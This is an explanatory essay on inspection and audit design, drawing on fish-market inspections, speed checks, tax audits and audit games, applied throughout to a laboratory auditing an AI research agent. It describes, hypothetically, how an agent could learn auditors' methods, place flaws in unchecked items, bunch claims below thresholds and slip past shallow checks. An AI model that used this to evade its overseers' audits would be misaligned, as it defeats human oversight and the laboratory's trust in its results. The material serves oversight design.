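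The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left 23 without. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a regular timetable, such as every Tuesday at ten, and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. The researchers also varied the frequency separately, with one visit a week for some circuits and two for others. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

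Inspectors' records can't show what vendors sell after the inspectors leave. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak therefore trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like ordinary customers and tried to buy hake. The shoppers didn't know which markets were due for inspections, and they asked for hake even when none was on display. They made about 900 visits that September.

The researchers' model explains why more inspections might not mean fewer violations. Let v be the vendor's profit from selling hake, F the fine, and p the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection that day. Selling openly is worthwhile if p is below v/F. The vendor can also pay a cost h to hide the fish, which avoids the fine with probability e when an inspector comes. Selling hidden fish is worthwhile if

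p < (v − h) / ((1 − e)F).

Suppose v = 1, F = 18 and h = 0.1, values similar to those in the researchers' simulations. A vendor who knows no good hiding place stops selling once p exceeds 5.6%. A vendor who can escape the fine 70% of the time keeps selling until p reaches 16.7%. The authority therefore has to inspect three times as often to deter vendors who have learned where inspectors don't look.

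Each visit raises the vendor's estimate of p, which discourages selling, but it also shows the vendor how inspectors search. In the model, frequent inspections can therefore work worse than infrequent ones for a while, but better in the end. Suppose a vendor starts out as if they had seen two visits in 40 days, so the estimate is 5%. If inspectors come twice in the next ten days, it rises to 4/50, or 8%. The vendor hasn't yet worked out how to hide the fish, so they stop selling. If inspectors come five times instead, the estimate rises to 7/50, or 14%, but if five visits are enough to learn the 70% trick, the vendor goes on selling from a cooler at the back. If inspections continue at this pace for another ten days, the estimate reaches 20% and even hidden sales stop.

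The researchers also tested a publicity campaign. For each kind of inspection, the table shows how much more the share of stalls selling hake fell than in markets with neither inspections nor the campaign. The share includes stalls that kept their hake hidden.

| Kind of inspection | Extra fall in share of stalls selling hake | Chance of a difference this large if the two kinds worked equally well |
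|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable days | 19 percentage points | 3.6% |
| Regular timetable | 6 percentage points | |
| Once a week | 16 percentage points | 28% |
| Twice a week | 7 percentage points | |

Unpredictable inspections clearly did better than regular ones with the same number of visits per week, although they cost more because inspectors had to be on call. The effect of frequency is much less certain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say that doubling the visits "backfired", but the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a second weekly visit brought no visible benefit in the first month.

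Vendors found two main ways around the inspections. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to people who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and said it had been frozen since August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. The claim was often false. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" fish, and many vendors assured the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

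These tricks spread through the month. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or claimed it was frozen. Among vendors who had been inspected at least four times, almost all who still sold hake did so. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometers from any inspected one, the shoppers found neither trick. In uninspected markets closer by, about 4% of vendors used one or the other, presumably because some had heard about the inspections from other people.

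An authority that looked only at the stalls would have overestimated the effect of its inspections. Inspections reduced the share of stalls with fresh hake on display by 18 percentage points. When hidden and supposedly frozen fish were also counted, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it judged its audits by whether the flaws its auditors know how to find become rarer. It needs a second measure that the agent has had no chance to learn, like the one the mystery shoppers provided.

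Vendors also seem to have learned where and when inspectors went. A given vendor sold more hake, and was less likely to hide it, at markets and on weekdays without inspections. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience. The researchers also hadn't specified their tests of learning before they collected the data.

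An unpredictable timetable made it harder for vendors to sell only when inspectors were away, but it didn't make inspectors look in the cooler. They needed to search more thoroughly to find what was hidden there, and they could have defeated the "frozen" excuse by applying the law. In the model, reducing e from 70% to zero brings the necessary inspection rate back down from 16.7% to 5.6%. Reducing e may be cheaper than tripling the number of visits.

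A laboratory can also tell its agent how many results it checked last month without showing how it checked them. A market inspector can't hide the method this way, because a vendor learns that inspections happen by watching one. An agent that adapts to reviewers' feedback may still work out some of the laboratory's method from what the reviewers reject.

The publicity campaign asked consumers in some neighborhoods not to buy hake in September. On its own, the campaign reduced total sales by about 13 percentage points, as much as inspections did, and vendors in those markets neither hid nor "froze" their fish. It worked by reducing what vendors could gain from selling hake, so they had no inspections to evade. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign.

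### When announced checks deter more

Secrecy is sometimes the wrong choice. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an authority with very few inspections does better in the long run by concentrating them on one market than by splitting them equally between two. The economist Edward Lazear had made a similar argument about speeding drivers and school exams. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) concludes that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam will cover, because they might not study at all if it could cover anything. He advises police to keep their locations secret, though, when officers are plentiful or fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding (*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, 2004 working paper).

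Suppose ten agents work at ten separate sites and each delivers 100 items. The penalty for a violation is nine times the gain, so the deterrence threshold is 10%. The inspector can make 40 checks, an average audit rate of 4%. If the inspector makes four checks at every site, each agent gains an average of 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.6 from a violation, and all ten break the rule. If the inspector announces ten checks at each of four sites and none at the other six, the four agents at the checked sites no longer gain by breaking the rule, so the same 40 checks deter four agents instead of none.

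The inspector has to announce which four sites will be checked. If the inspector picked them at random and kept them secret, every agent would still face an average rate of 4%, and nobody would comply. The agents also have to believe that the checks will take place, so commitment matters here too. If the inspector makes 11 checks per site to stay slightly above the threshold, 40 checks cover only three sites.

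*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a more extreme example. Half of a town's 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can't tell them apart and can check only 50 people. If they check 50 at random, all 50 potential criminals commit a crime. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes do. Eye color has nothing to do with criminality here, and helps only because it divides people into groups that know whether they will be checked.

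Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix of citizens, police who want to minimize crime need at most two levels of checking and sometimes only one. Suppose five of the ten agents would comply at an audit rate of 3% and the other five only at 20%, and the inspector doesn't know which are which. Spreading 40 checks evenly audits every site at 4% and deters five agents. Announcing 20 checks at each of two sites deters only two. Concentrating checks helps when the even rate is just below what most agents would respond to, but it does harm when the even rate already deters many of them.

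Belgian police used a version of this policy when they announced the places and times of some of their speed checks. Eeckhout and colleagues studied checks covering 6.5 million cars in one province between 2000 and 2003. To estimate how much announced checks deterred speeding, they compared drivers on the announced stretches with drivers elsewhere. They estimated that the lives saved by additional checks would be worth about as much as the checks would cost.

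This assumes that people can't easily move between the checked group and the unchecked one, as Eeckhout and colleagues state. In their example, nobody can change eye color. But suppose a single agent works at all ten sites and wants to commit ten violations. When the inspector announces checks at four sites, the agent moves everything to the other six. It still commits ten violations, none of which can be caught, so it gains 10. If the inspector had spread the checks evenly, the agent would have expected to gain 10 × 0.6 = 6. The policy that deterred four separate agents makes matters worse here, because the inspector gave up a 4% chance of catching each violation and got no deterrence in return.

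Whether an AI laboratory should announce where it will check therefore depends on how much control its agents have over where the flaws go. Announced checks might work if the laboratory assigns each copy of an agent one fixed task, because a copy working on a checked task can't move its shortcuts to another copy's task. But if an agent plans its own experiments, or decides which evidence to use for a claim, it can put the weak work wherever nobody will look. The laboratory should then keep its random choice of checks private, even if its budget is too small to deter violations, because it will at least catch some of them.

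### How long to wait between inspections

An inspector who visits the same party repeatedly has to choose how long to wait between visits. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality rises and falls over time. Effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. The regulator commits in advance to an inspection policy intended to keep the firm making an effort.

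If the regulator cares mainly about effort, the best inspections are random and equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one took place. For example, an inspector might have a 10% chance of visiting each week, which gives an average gap of ten weeks. If visits were exactly ten weeks apart, the firm would have little reason to try hard until the next one was close.

If the regulator cares mainly about information, fixed intervals are better. An inspector who visits at random sometimes returns when there is little new to learn. If the chance of a visit is 10% each week, there is a 19% chance of another visit within two weeks and a 12% chance of no visit for twenty weeks, by which time quality may have changed a lot. Varas and colleagues give aircraft maintenance as an example of scheduled inspection, because its main purpose is to find hazards in time. Their example of random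 inspection is restaurant hygiene, because a kitchen can be cleaned up just for a scheduled visit.

When both purposes matter, the best policy combines the two. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others on a list for random inspection.

The firm still has an incentive to maintain its equipment during the inspection holiday, because equipment it neglects then may still be bad when inspections resume. Such a holiday would suit a code library that a research agent maintains for months, since a bug introduced in March will probably still be there in May. It wouldn't suit separate experiments, because if the auditors promise not to look at March's results, the agent can cut corners on all of them and do careful work again in April.

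Random timing isn't always best, even when compliance is the goal. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the agent can report its own lapses, and the inspector wants to encourage both reporting and good behavior. Wagner and Knoepfle find that the inspector can achieve the greatest possible compliance by inspecting on fixed dates and suspending the cycle while the agent is admitting to a problem. A laboratory could try this with an agent that reliably reports its own mistakes, but it would first need another way to find out whether the agent does.

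## Choosing what to audit: risk scores, random draws and past findings

The schedules compared so far treat every missed violation as equally bad. In a laboratory, a flaw in a release test can do far more damage than one in a side experiment, so auditors who can make only a few checks will want to check the important items more often. But if they check the other items too rarely, an agent that adapts can put its flaws there.

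### Spreading checks by harm

Suppose an agent delivers three items, and an undetected flaw would do the laboratory 10 units of harm in the first, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The auditors can do only one full check, and they choose the item at random. For simplicity, we assume that a check finds any flaw present and that a flaw found in time does no harm. If an item has audit rate p and an undetected flaw in it would do harm h, the average harm from a flaw in that item is (1 − p)h.

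Auditors who don't know what the agent wants can plan for the worst case, in which the flaw is wherever the expected loss is largest. With no checks, that is the first item, with a loss of 10. Raising its audit rate to 60% lowers the loss to 4, the same as for the second item. After that, the auditors have to raise both rates together, because lowering only one loss would leave the worst case at 4. They run out of checks at rates of about 71% and 29%, when both losses are 2.86. The third item gets no checks, since a flaw there would cause an expected loss of only 2 even without them.

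In general, every audited item ends up with the same expected loss L, so its audit rate is p = 1 − L/h. Items with a harm below L have a rate of zero. If the auditors have B checks to spread over k items, adding up the rates gives

L = (k − B) / (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/hₖ).

Here that is (2 − 1) / (1/10 + 1/4) = 2.86.

| How the auditors assign the check | Audit rates | Expected loss if the flaw is in the worst place | Expected loss if the flaw is equally likely to be in each item |
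|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 71%, 29%, 0% | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| In proportion to harm | 62.5%, 25%, 12.5% | 3.75 | 2.83 |
| Always the most harmful item | 100%, 0%, 0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Evenly | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.67 | 3.56 |

If flaws are accidents, the auditors should always check the first item. If an agent chooses where the flaws go, that policy results in a loss of 4, because the agent can put them in the second item, which is never checked. An even split is the worst of the four policies in both cases.

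Computer scientists study this problem as a security game. A defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to protecting each one with some probability, and an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses a target. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a punishment whose size the defender also chooses. Its main example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. Heavy punishment deters violations but also does harm, such as making the workplace fearful.

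To find the best policy, Blocki and colleagues extend a method that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each target, the defender finds the best audit rates under which the attacker would still prefer that target, then picks the best of these solutions. Apart from some extreme cases, the resulting policy gives the attacker the same expected payoff from attacking any target that the defender audits. The policy in the table instead equalizes the defender's losses.

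The difference matters when the agent's gains don't match the laboratory's losses. Suppose the agent gains 1.5 from an undetected flaw in either of the first two items, 1 from a flaw in the third, and nothing if it is caught. If the auditors check each of the first two items half the time, the agent expects to gain 0.75 from a flaw in either of them and 1 from a flaw in the third. It therefore chooses the third, and the laboratory loses only 2. But if the agent gains 3 from the first item instead of the 1.5 the auditors assumed, it will put the flaw there and the laboratory will lose 5 on average. Equalizing the expected losses limits the average loss to 2.86, whatever the agent gains from each flaw. A laboratory that doesn't know what its agents gain from a flaw should probably accept the slightly higher loss of 2.86.

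*Audit Games* has a single inspector. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several, some of whom may lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. The benefit of hiring another auditor can depend heavily on what that auditor can check. In the three-item example, adding a second auditor who can check anything lowers the worst expected loss from 2.86 to 1.18, but adding one who can check only the third item leaves it at 2.86.

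### Cutoffs and crowding

Auditors can also choose items by what the agent reports. In Das and colleagues' model, agents that lie make the false claim with the highest expected reward after penalties. In the earlier example, the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 for reporting no improvement, a small one or a large one, and the penalty is 10. If the laboratory audits small claims at 10% and large claims at 15%, a false small claim yields 2 − 1 = 1 on average and a false large claim yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Agents with no improvement therefore all claim a large one. The laboratory could cut its audits of small claims to just over 5% without changing anyone's report.

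Tax authorities are usually more suspicious of reports of low income. In 1985 Reinganum and Wilde analyzed a rule in which the authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more. They showed that with fixed taxes and fines, this rule does at least as well as auditing everyone with the same probability.

Suppose 100 taxpayers earn £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £100,000. The fine equals the tax evaded, so the deterrence threshold is 50%, and the authority can carry out 30 audits. If it audits everyone at the same 30% rate, nobody reports any income. If it instead audits every report below £31,000, the 30 people who earn less than that report truthfully. The other 70 all report exactly £31,000, because a lower figure would bring an audit and a higher one would mean more tax. Economists call this "bunching". Taxpayers now report 52% of all income, but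 all 30 audits are of honest returns, and all the evasion is in returns the authority doesn't audit.

The authority could do much better with the same 30 audits, because an audit doesn't have to be certain to deter lying. It could raise the cutoff to £60,000 and audit a random 30 of the 59 returns below it. A 51% chance of an audit would still give those 59 people no reason to lie, and taxpayers would report 84% of all income. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png made a more general case for random audits in 1989, using a model with risk-averse taxpayers.

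According to *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data*, research on monitoring thresholds has found that reported revenue does bunch around the cutoffs in practice. A laboratory that checks every claimed improvement above five percentage points should likewise expect some claims of 4.9 points. A few random checks below that threshold might not deter these claims, but they would show the laboratory that something was wrong.

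### Why a risk score needs random audits

A risk score uses many features of an item to predict how likely it is to be flawed. Auditors usually train the score on past audits, then check the items with the highest scores, but they learn only about the items they check.

Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 monthly results concern new methods and 800 are routine comparisons. Early audits find flaws in 20% of the new-method results and 1% of the routine ones. Auditors who use a risk score trained on these audits spend all 50 of their monthly checks on new methods and find ten flawed results. If the agent then starts cutting corners on routine comparisons and their flaw rate rises to 10%, 80 flawed results a month go undetected. Retraining the score doesn't help, because the new audits include no routine comparisons. The auditors have no reason to doubt the score, since they still find ten flawed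 results a month.

Now suppose they reserve ten of the 50 checks for random routine results. They then find about two fewer flaws a month, since the other 40 checks find eight instead of ten and the random ones rarely find anything. After three months they have made 30 random checks. The chance that these have found two or more flaws is only 4% if the routine flaw rate is still 1%, but 82% if it has risen to 10%. Over those three months, the laboratory has missed about six flaws it would otherwise have found, in exchange for a good chance of noticing a rise that adds 80 flaws a month.

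Auditors can also combine targeting and estimation in one sample, provided every item has a known chance of selection. If each suspicious item has a 50% chance of being checked and each ordinary item a 2% chance, auditors count each flaw found in a suspicious item as two and each flaw found in an ordinary item as 50. The total is right on average, but finding a single flaw in an ordinary item raises the estimate by 50. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tested an algorithm with both aims on IRS audit data. The algorithm raised about as much revenue as methods that ignored estimation and gave unbiased estimates of non-compliance, but the estimates were more variable.

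No weighting can correct for items that had no chance of selection. The equal-loss policy never checks the third item, so the auditors would not find out if a flaw there caused a loss of 20 instead of 2. Giving that item a 5% chance of being checked would raise the worst expected loss only from 2.86 to 3.00, which seems worthwhile.

### Research audits at the IRS

The IRS combines risk scores with random audits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the scores in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2025 the IRS had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection, 18 of them in operation. In most of the projects a model produces a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead.

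The IRS also audits rich people more often, roughly as it would under a policy based on harm. It audited 6.6% of individual returns for 2021 with incomes of $10 million or more, compared with 0.9% of those with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual data book.

The random audits come from the National Research Program. The IRS uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and how many tax credits it pays out wrongly, and to update the models that select ordinary audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the program shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2014, and to about 4,000 for 2021. Officials expected it to stay at 4,000.

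The IRS has also changed how it picks these returns. It used to group them by features such as income and self-employment, then draw at random within each group. It now uses AI models to help draw two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, the models group returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of non-compliance. The IRS then draws at random within each group, so every return has some chance of selection. For the second, of 2,500, it picks returns whose filers are likely to owe much more tax than they reported.

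Only the random sample of 1,500 returns can show the IRS what its risk scores miss. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, so if the sample stays at that size, about three audits in a thousand will be random. This might be enough to estimate a national total, but it leaves few returns from particular groups. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. Cutting a sample to a fifth of its size more than doubles the margin of error. The IRS hopes to fill such gaps with data from ordinary audits, but this would bring back some of the selection problem that the random audits were meant to solve.

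Ordinary audits are becoming scarcer too. Revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal 2025 after staff cuts, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to retrain the models when a new tax law changes how people behave. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing returns because it might not have staff to do the audits. Even before the cuts, the IRS left some scores unchanged for years. GAO found scores in one automated selection program that the agency had not updated since 2001.

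### Random and score-based audits in Norway

*Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) describes how Norway's tax authority used random audits to build a risk score from scratch. In 2013 the authority picked out about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions and audited a random 15,000 of them by correspondence. It then trained a model on the results to predict whether a person's deductions were unjustified, using about 50 characteristics, including past returns. The next year it scored everyone again and audited the 6,500 people above a threshold.

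The score predicted errors well. In the random sample, auditors corrected about 20% of returns overall, but only 5% of those in the lowest quarter of the scoring range and more than 40% of those in the highest.

People with high risk scores also changed their behavior more after an audit. Claims fell by about 6,700 kroner in total over the four years after a random audit, and by about 21,000 kroner over the three years after a score-based one. Most of this difference comes from who was selected, since people with the highest scores in the random sample reduced their claims by almost 18,000 kroner. Løyland and colleagues can't tell how much of the reduction came from people learning the rules and how much from their becoming more afraid to cheat.

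The random audits cost about 1,330 kroner each, or 20 million in total. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, each brought in about 2,600 kroner of tax, counting the corrections and the later change in claims. The audits that supplied the training data therefore raised more than they cost. This was possible because the authority drew its random sample from people with large deductions, where errors are common, but the audits revealed nothing about people with smaller claims. Similarly, a laboratory that randomly checks only results that already look important will learn nothing from those checks about its other results.

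Løyland and colleagues also estimate that audits would have been worth their cost for anyone with a score above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the authority audited only people with scores above 0.75. The estimate excludes the burden on taxpayers, but the authority was still leaving money uncollected.

Taxpayers showed no sign of bunching just below the threshold. They could hardly have aimed to land there, since they didn't know their scores and the authority set the threshold according to how many audits it could manage. Most people who passed an audit never learned that they had been audited, so they had little evidence about the score. An AI agent that gets feedback on thousands of results might work out much more about how it is scored. A laboratory that wants to protect its score could follow the Norwegian practice and tell the agent only about the checks it fails.

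The score can also guide cheaper measures, such as the letters mentioned earlier that asked people to recheck their deductions. *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized comparison among the roughly 15,000 people with the highest scores in 2018. An audit cost about five times as much as a letter and reduced deductions by about five times as much. A laboratory could run a similar comparison on its most suspicious results, fully checking some and asking the agent to review others itself. It would need to check the self-reviewed results afterwards, since the agent may just describe a doubtful claim better instead of withdrawing it.

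### Auditing the people who were caught before

A risk score may use past findings because they predict future flaws, but auditors can also use those findings as a threat. In a history-dependent audit, the chance of being checked depends on what earlier audits of the same party found. Joseph Greenberg analyzed such a system for taxpayers in 1984, and Winston Harrington analyzed one for polluting firms in 1988. Harrington wanted to explain why firms often obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were low.

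Suppose an inspector oversees 100 parties and can make ten checks a month. Each party gains 1 a month by breaking a rule if it isn't caught, and loses 4 if it is. The deterrence threshold is therefore a 20% chance of being checked, so auditing every party at the same 10% rate deters nobody.

The inspector now divides the parties into two groups. Everyone starts in the light group, where the audit rate is 7%. Anyone caught there spends the next 12 months in the heavy group, where the inspector checks every month. Each check also lowers the party's payoff by 1 because answering questions takes time. Getting caught in the light group therefore lowers the party's payoff by 4 immediately and by about 11 more over the following year, allowing for the few checks it would have had anyway. A violation in the light group changes the party's payoff by 0.93 − 0.07 × 15 = −0.12 on average, so everyone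 complies. The heavy group stays empty, and the inspector needs seven checks a month instead of more than 20.

The heavy group is a threat in this example only because the checks are a burden. Otherwise, a party that always complied would be equally well off in both groups. In Harrington's and Greenberg's models, the heavy group is a threat even without this burden, because close monitoring takes away the chance to cheat. In Harrington's model, firms in the heavy group comply partly to return to the light group, so an audit rate that would not deter them by itself can be enough. But some of them want to return because they can cheat there, so compliance is incomplete.

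Greenberg gets closer to full compliance by adding a permanent group that nobody leaves. In an example with the same gain of 1 and loss of 4, checks are no burden and parties care about next month almost as much as this one. The inspector checks the light group at 10% and moves anyone caught cheating to probation, where the audit rate is only 5%. Parties that pass a check on probation return to the light group, and those that fail go to the permanent group, which the inspector checks every month. Parties cheat in the light group but comply on probation, because getting caught again would end their cheating for good. With 100 parties, about two-thirds are on probation and complying at any time, and the inspector makes fewer than seven checks a month. Greenberg showed that if taxpayers are patient enough, even a very small audit budget can keep the share who cheat as low as the authority likes.

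These schemes can fail if many parties break the rule at once. In the two-group example, suppose all 100 parties break it in the first month. The inspector catches seven, and checking them again uses seven of the next month's ten checks. The remaining three are too few to deter the other 93 parties. By the third month the heavy group has ten members and uses the whole budget, so the other 90 face no checks. Copies of one model might all break the rule at once, which separate firms are unlikely to do.

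Using past findings to choose audits also requires the inspector to recognize the same party later. A firm that closes and reopens under another name escapes its record, and it is an open question whether an AI agent has a lasting identity that a record could be tied to.

The party must also care about the future. If there is a 20% chance each month that its project will end, it can expect to serve only about four of the 12 months in the heavy group. The audit rate needed to deter it in the light group then rises from about 6% to about 12%, which is more than the inspector has the capacity for.

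False alarms are another problem because they put honest parties in the heavy group. If 5% of checks wrongly report a violation, about four honest parties will be in the group at any time. Checking them every month brings the total to almost 11 checks, which is over budget even before counting parties that another false alarm keeps there longer. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the heavy group would usually have one member or none, and the scheme would still work.

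There is little direct evidence on whether such threats change behavior. The British random audits described earlier suggest some caution, since taxpayers' later reports were more consistent with the authority having gained information than with taxpayers fearing closer scrutiny.

Even if its agents face no future consequences, a laboratory can still use past findings by linking them to the work instead of the agent. If auditors find a flaw in a data pipeline, they can check the next ten results that use the same pipeline, whichever agent produced them. This might not deter any agents, but it would catch flaws that share a cause.

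## When a check misses flaws or accuses the honest

The audit rates calculated so far mostly assume that a check always finds the flaw and never accuses an honest agent. Real auditors miss flaws and accuse honest agents, and a laboratory that ignores these errors will run too few checks or trust the wrong kind.

### Sensitivity and the deterrence threshold

The chance of catching a violation is the audit rate p times the check sensitivity s. To deter an agent that gains g from a violation and loses f if caught, this product has to reach the deterrence threshold:

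ps ≥ g / (g + f).

With a penalty nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%. A laboratory whose checks find only 30% of flaws has to audit 333 out of 1,000 results instead of 100. If its checks find less than 10% of flaws, no audit rate is high enough. At a sensitivity of 5%, the auditors could check every result and the agent would still gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average from each violation.

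Checking each result several times might help. Three auditors who each find 5% of flaws would together find about 14% if they find them independently. If all three read the code without running it, the second and third will add very little.

The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, commonly plans its samples to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. It warns in its glossary that the real chance may be lower because measurements can miss defects.

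Senior tax examiners also miss about half of evasion, according to a 1991 estimate by Feinstein that Kasper and Alm cite in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*. With a 75% fine, deterrence requires detecting 57% of evasion, so evasion would still pay even if examiners like these audited every return. For each dollar of hidden tax, the evader would keep the 50 cents that examiners missed and pay a fine of about 38 cents on the 50 cents they found.

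Kasper and Alm also tested whether people respond to the product ps. In Vienna, 333 participants received an income in each of 28 rounds and chose how much of it to report to a simulated tax office. Before each choice, they saw the probability of an audit and the share of hidden income it would find. In some rounds, an audit had an 18% chance of happening and would find all hidden income. In others, it had a 60% chance and would find 30%, so the product was also 18%. People reported about the same amount in both cases. They reported less than half of their income when the product was below 20%, and about three-quarters when it was close to 50%. More frequent audits could therefore make up for less thorough ones when people knew both numbers, but real taxpayers seldom know either.

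### Shallow and deep checks

If checking more often and checking more thoroughly are interchangeable, a laboratory should choose whichever takes less of its auditors' time. Suppose its auditors have 500 hours a month to check 1,000 results. A one-hour check, in which the auditor reads the write-up and skims the code, finds 20% of flaws. A ten-hour check, in which the auditor also repeats part of the experiment, finds 90%.

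With one-hour checks, the auditors cover half of the results and find 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the flaws. With ten-hour checks, they cover 5% of the results and find 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The shallow check does better because each hour spent on it adds 20 percentage points of sensitivity, compared with 9 for the deep check. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the deterrence threshold is 10%, which the shallow checks just reach and the deep checks miss by more than half.

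However, a check can become less sensitive as agents adapt. The Chilean fish vendors learned where inspectors didn't look, and a research agent may learn what a shallow one-hour check misses. If that check's sensitivity falls from 20% to 2%, it finds only 1% of flaws, and the deep check becomes the better choice.

| How the auditors spend 500 hours | Flaws found before the agent adapts | Flaws found after it learns to pass the shallow check |
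|---|---|---|
| 500 one-hour checks | 10% | 1% |
| 50 ten-hour checks | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 250 one-hour checks and 25 ten-hour checks | 7.25% | 2.75% |

The mixed policy is never the best of the three, but it lets the laboratory find out whether the agent has adapted. If 10% of results are flawed, the 25 deep checks a month will find about 27 flawed results in a year. The laboratory can give these to auditors who don't know the verdict and allow one hour for each result. If the shallow check still works, the auditors should spot five or six of the flaws. If its sensitivity has fallen to 2%, they will probably spot one or none.

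When measurement error is too large to ignore, the IAEA also divides its sample among methods suited to different sizes of defect, from gross ones to slight biases. In one common plan, it makes as few of the most precise measurements as it can while still meeting its target.

### Weak audits that reduce compliance

An auditor who misses a flaw may also encourage the agent to repeat it. Kasper and Alm tested this by comparing people they had just audited with people who had the same chance of an audit but weren't audited. An audit that found all the hidden income raised the share of income people reported in the next round by about 4 percentage points. They estimate that an audit that found nothing would lower it by about 5 points.

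The estimate for the useless audit is the less certain of the two. If such audits had no effect, a difference that large would still appear about 7% of the time. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since even the least thorough audits in the experiment found 30% of hidden income. By the same estimates, an audit that finds about half of the hidden income, as Feinstein's examiners did, leaves later reporting roughly unchanged.

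The effect lasted only one round. After weak audits, people who had been reporting most of their income reported less, but those who had been reporting little did not. The participants already knew the odds in every round, so the audit gave them no new information. A research agent that doesn't know how good its auditors are would learn about them when a flaw got past, so it might respond more strongly than these participants.

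American tax audits have become much shallower. In the 1990s the IRS did more than 80% of its audits in person, but by 2023 it did about 85% by post. A postal audit costs an average of $564 and a face-to-face audit $6,418, which is roughly the ratio between the one-hour and ten-hour checks. Beer and colleagues compared about 17,000 self-employed people whose 2014 returns the IRS had audited with similar people it hadn't audited. They weighted the comparison group to match the audited group on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's risk scores.

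| Kind of audit | Change in reported tax if the audit began before the next return | Change if it began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | 42% increase | 21% increase |
| Postal | 3% fall in the first year, 6% in the second | 26% increase |

Reported tax fell after early postal audits, which fits the idea that weak checks embolden people. But late postal audits are just as impersonal and narrow, and they raised reported tax by about as much as face-to-face audits did. Beer and colleagues found that differences in the tax issues covered by early and late audits didn't explain the gap. They suspect a psychological cause. Many people may not realize that a letter is an audit. In a survey of people the IRS had audited by post, most said they had never had an audit. The IRS also didn't choose people for these audits at random, so some difference that the weighting missed could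 be responsible.

A cheap audit can still be good value. A late postal audit raised reported tax by $1,294 in the first year, more than twice what the audit cost. An early face-to-face audit raised reported tax by about $2,500 a year, but at that rate it would take more than two years to cover its cost from later reporting alone.

### False alarms

Suppose an AI model checks all 1,000 results, 20 of which are flawed. The model finds 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound results. It flags 16 flawed results and 49 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real, because the base rate, the share of results that are flawed, is only 2%. If a person needs ten hours to settle each alarm, the 65 alarms will take 650 hours, more than the whole budget. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 26 alarms, 16 of them real.

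The laboratory could save those hours by penalizing the agent for every alarm without investigating. But an honest agent would then suffer penalties too, which makes honesty less attractive. If a check accuses an honest agent with probability a, and the agent then loses f, the audit rate needed for deterrence becomes

p ≥ g / (s(g + f) − af).

With g = 1, f = 9 and a sensitivity of 80%, the laboratory has to audit 12.5% of results if there are no false alarms, 13.2% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 18.9% if it is 30%. If an imperfect check accuses honest and dishonest agents equally often, no audit rate is high enough, since behaving well doesn't reduce the agent's risk of being accused.

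Game theorists handle false alarms by treating a check as a statistical test, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the inspector's problem as an extension of hypothesis testing. Suppose an auditor repeats an experiment and compares the new score with the one the agent reported. The difference between two honest runs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever the new score is more than 1.64 points lower than the reported one, 5% of honest reports cause an alarm, and the auditor catches 91% of reports that exaggerate by three points. If the auditor raises the threshold to 2.33 points, only 1% of honest reports cause an alarm, but the auditor catches only 75% of the exaggerated ones.

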